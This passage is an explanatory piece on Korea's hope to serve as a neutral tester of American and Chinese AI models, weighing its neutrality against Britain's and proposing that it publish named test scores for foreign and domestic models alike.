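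Kim would like Korea to volunteer to test American and Chinese AI models if the two countries ever need a third to do it. The United States has proposed that it and China notify each other of serious AI incidents, but neither is likely to let the other inspect its most important models. Kim has also suggested that AI may eventually have an international control system like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. He told Britain in August that Korea would actively join any testing system in which the institutes took part together.

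Kim calls the plan a hope, and says that Korea first needs stronger testing skills and frontier technology of its own. But the better Korea becomes at building frontier models, the more it will compete with the companies it wants to judge. Its institute also has agreements with American developers, and China might not regard a close American ally as neutral. Britain has far better testers, but China might not regard it as neutral either. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까*, Brad Smith of Microsoft thinks Britain is well placed to lead on safety standards, partly because Washington may prefer British standards to the European Union's. Washington's preference would be unlikely to make British standards more acceptable to Beijing.

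Korea could start building a reputation for fairness without a treaty. It could run the same tests on Chinese open-weight models, the public versions of American models and the Korean models its government supports, and publish each model's scores by name. Foreign governments would have more reason to trust Korea's judgement of other countries' models if it had already published a bad result for one of its own.
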